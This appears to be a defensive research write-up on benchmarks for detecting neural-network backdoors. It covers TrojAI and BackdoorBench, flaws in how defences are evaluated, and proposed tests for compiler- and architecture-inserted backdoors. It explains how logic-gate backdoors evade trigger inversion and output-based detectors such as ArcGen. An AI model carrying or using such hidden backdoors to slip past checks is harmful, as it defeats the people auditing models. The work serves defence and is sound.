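| Where the attacker inserts the backdoor | TrojAI | BackdoorBench | BackdoorLLM | Trojan Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
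| Weights | Yes, mostly through poisoned training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model source code | No | A few gating operators | None listed | No |
| Architecture search | No | None listed | None listed | No |
| Exported file | No | None listed | None listed | No |
| Compiler | No | No | None listed | No |

The entry for gating operators is uncertain because it comes from the same survey that misdescribes Round 15. Even if that entry is right, the last three rows are still empty, which supports the survey's broader claim that benchmarks have gaps.

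Reese and colleagues name statistical analysis of the weights and trigger inversion as the two main families of detectors in TrojAI, and call trigger inversion arguably the more successful. Neither is suited to detecting a backdoor made from exact logic gates, which leaves the weights unchanged and gives trigger inversion no gradient to follow. A detector could therefore rank first in TrojAI and miss every backdoor of this type.

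### How researchers evaluate defences

Many defenders do not use a shared benchmark. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Released source code | about 80% |
| Tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images | over 73% |
| Considered an attacker who adapts to the defence | about 58% |
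| Tested on ImageNet-1K, a large image collection | about 20% |
| Measured how well the attack was hidden | 5% (9 papers) |

The five attacks that researchers used most often were also old, the newest dating from 2021. Papers reported attack success far more often than clean accuracy, which appeared in about 48% of papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences. Without clean accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a repair ruined the model. Most papers did not discuss what their defence does to a model with no backdoor, although most of the models a defender checks will be clean.

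The reviewers write in their introduction that defences are "almost never" tested against adaptive attackers. This contradicts their count, in which 58% of papers include such a test, though these tests can be easy to pass.

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences against five attacks on three datasets and four network designs. The 2,798 experiments they counted as successful took more than 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence, Metasift, worked across all four designs, cutting attack success to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The others either left the attack working or destroyed the model's accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift stopped the hardest attack only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Tests on these two datasets therefore lead to opposite conclusions about Metasift.

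All five attacks poison the training data, and the review defines backdoors as attacks on training, so it doesn't measure how any defence performs against a malicious graph. It is still good evidence that defenders test too narrowly.

### Many architectures, but no architectural backdoors

A benchmark can include many network designs but no architectural backdoors. In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on 16,896 models, including ResNets, MobileNets and vision transformers.

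Some backdoor detectors send a fixed set of inputs to many clean and backdoored models and learn to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. Two earlier detectors of this type had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on a simple network like those in their training set, but only 0.47 to 0.54 on MobileNetV2, which is no better than guessing. Different architectures produce different outputs for the same inputs, and the detectors had learned patterns specific to one architecture.

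ArcGen passes each model's outputs through extra layers that remove differences caused by the model's design. It trains a second network to predict the design from the processed outputs, and trains the layers to make those predictions fail. It also trains the layers to produce similar results for models with the same backdoor but different designs. This improved detection on unfamiliar designs by up to 42.5%.

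In these benchmarks, the attacker controls the training data and the weights, and the backdoor is in the weights. The architecture is treated only as background variation that the detector should ignore, whereas in an architectural backdoor it contains the attack.

ArcGen would also fail to detect a backdoor with an exact trigger detector, and more training examples would not help, because ArcGen uses only a model's outputs. The logic-gate backdoor f(x)(1 − d*(x)) gives the same outputs as the clean network f(x) on every input without the trigger, so ArcGen could not distinguish the two models unless one of its inputs happened to contain the trigger.

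### How many models a test needs

Suppose a defender tests a new detector on 30 backdoored models and it finds all of them. The true miss rate could still be close to 10%. If it were exactly 10%, the chance of no misses in 30 models would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, which is unlikely but possible. The highest miss rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, after n models without a miss, satisfies

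$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

| Backdoored models tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The third row matches the training set of TrojAI's Round 13, in which half of the 128 models had a backdoor. The first row represents a benchmark that divides 30 models equally among six insertion points, so even a perfect result would provide very little evidence about any one of them.

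The formula also assumes that the models are independent. If 30 files contain the same malicious branch, finding it in all of them is closer to one success than to 30. Benchmarks should also apply the formula to clean models, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 30 of them could still have a false alarm rate of almost 10%.

### A test for insertion by compilers

A test of compiler backdoors would have to include each model's source graph, the compiler's intermediate representations and the compiled file. The organisers could then vary which of these the defender receives. A company that compiles its own models has all of them, whereas someone who downloads a compiled model has only the compiled file.

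Each backdoored model needs a clean counterpart compiled with the same compiler version, settings and target chip. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognising the compiler. A similar problem arose in TrojAI with models that classify network traffic. In the second of two rounds, the organisers randomised the network addresses in the data so that models could not rely on them.

The clean models should also contain harmless oddities, such as unusual fusions, extra checks and local changes to a standard design. If every clean graph matched a standard design exactly, any extra operator would reveal the backdoor, and the benchmark would be far easier than detecting backdoors in practice. Reese and colleagues noticed the equivalent effect with weights. When the organisers made all the models from one original, detectors could look for odd differences from it.

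A benchmark needs several compilers, including at least one that is absent from the defenders' training set. This would show whether a detector recognises malicious operators in general or only the changes that one compiler makes.

For an attack like ImpNet, the organisers also need to record which operators the compiler added and track them as later steps merge or rename them. Defenders could then earn credit for locating the backdoor. If the compiler added 12 operators and a defender flagged 20, including nine of the 12, the defender would have found 75% of the backdoor, and 45% of the flags would be correct.

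This record also avoids an ambiguity in the "clean" label, which can cover models that have exploitable weaknesses. TrojAI's researchers found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models had learned without an attacker, and Chen and colleagues found natural triggers in 31 popular models. A detector that reports one of these in a "clean" model has found a real weakness, but not an inserted operator.

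DcL-BD adds no operators, so a benchmark has to apply the label "backdoored" to a combination of model, compiler and chip. One of its backdoors worked in one of six settings. Labelling that model "backdoored" in all six would penalise a defender who correctly found nothing wrong in the other five.

Before release, the organisers should check that every backdoor still works in the compiled file, since an optimisation could remove or break it. This check would have caught the four mislabelled models in TrojAI's first round.

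Such a set need not require much extra training, because a detector made of gates doesn't change the weights and the organisers can reuse each trained model. Compiling a clean and a backdoored version of 300 trained models with each of three compilers would give 1,800 files. The organisers should keep files from the same trained model in the same set and not count them as fully independent samples.

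### Tests for architecture search and multiple triggers

Tampering with an architecture search happens before there is a model, so a benchmark for it has to distribute records of whole searches. Each record would contain the search space, the score, the random choices, the log of candidates and the final structure. The organisers would leave some searches untouched and tamper with others by altering the score, adding a malicious block or inserting a hidden shortcut.

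EVAS makes labelling difficult because its structures contain only ordinary operators. The benchmark would need to record both whether anyone tampered with the search and how easily a trigger generator can fool the finished model compared with a familiar design. Both labels are necessary because an untampered search can produce a vulnerable structure, and a tampered search can fail to produce one. The organisers would also have to repeat the untampered search many times to learn how much vulnerability varies by chance.

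A test of multi-trigger removal should include backdoors that activate when any trigger is present, when all are present, and when at least a set number are present. It should also withhold some triggers from the defender. After the repair, the organisers would test every combination of triggers, which is practical because five triggers have only 31 combinations.

Average scores would be misleading here. Suppose any one of five triggers activates a backdoor and a repair disables four of them. If the organisers test each trigger equally often, attack success falls from 100% to 20%, and the repair's fidelity is 0.8 if accuracy is unchanged. But an attacker who knows the fifth trigger still succeeds every time. The score should therefore use the most successful remaining trigger combination. The test must also include combinations that did nothing before the repair, because removing one detector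 from an "all" design can leave a backdoor that needs fewer triggers.

Childress and colleagues also call for benchmarks that mark the malicious part of each graph, so that researchers can measure how much of it a repair removes. They acknowledge that marking operators at scale is a lot of work. Marking them should be easier in attacks the organisers build themselves, since their software can record each operator it adds.

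### Objections to building such sets

Publishing attacks could help attackers, but TrojAI's experience shows that defenders benefit too. Reese told AFCEA, a US association for defence technology, that a team from the Alan Turing Institute had used TrojAI's public data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents, although the institute was not part of the programme. The risk depends on what the organisers release. A compiled image classifier with a known backdoor is of little use to a criminal, but a working malicious compiler could put a backdoor in any model. The organisers could run the compiler themselves and publish only its output, but other researchers would then have to trust the organisers' account of how they made the files.

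Benchmarks also encourage overfitting. A hidden test set and a holdout set help, but if the same software generated both of them and the training set, a detector can learn patterns specific to that software and still pass. TrojAI made overfitting harder in later rounds by releasing fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned. Childress and colleagues propose regular competitions in which both attacks and defences change. These would address the reliance on old attacks that Abad and colleagues found, but someone would have to fund them and decide when a new attack is different enough to include.

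The hardest objection to answer is that real samples are scarce, so a benchmark made by researchers measures how well defenders find backdoors that researchers built. Childress and colleagues suggest adding models that Protect AI's scanner has flagged on public hubs, although they call these models suspicious rather than confirmed. The flags on the SoccerTwos files, for example, are probably false alarms. A benchmark that labelled every flagged model "backdoored" would reward detectors for repeating the scanner's mistakes.

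Flagged files would be more useful for testing detectors for false alarms, once someone had traced the suspicious paths and found them harmless. Ordinary public models could serve the same purpose. Küchler and colleagues collected 1,680 ONNX files for their scan, and a set that large would contain far more variety than benchmark organisers could invent. A few of the files might contain real backdoors, so someone should examine any file that several unrelated detectors flag before the organisers count it as clean.
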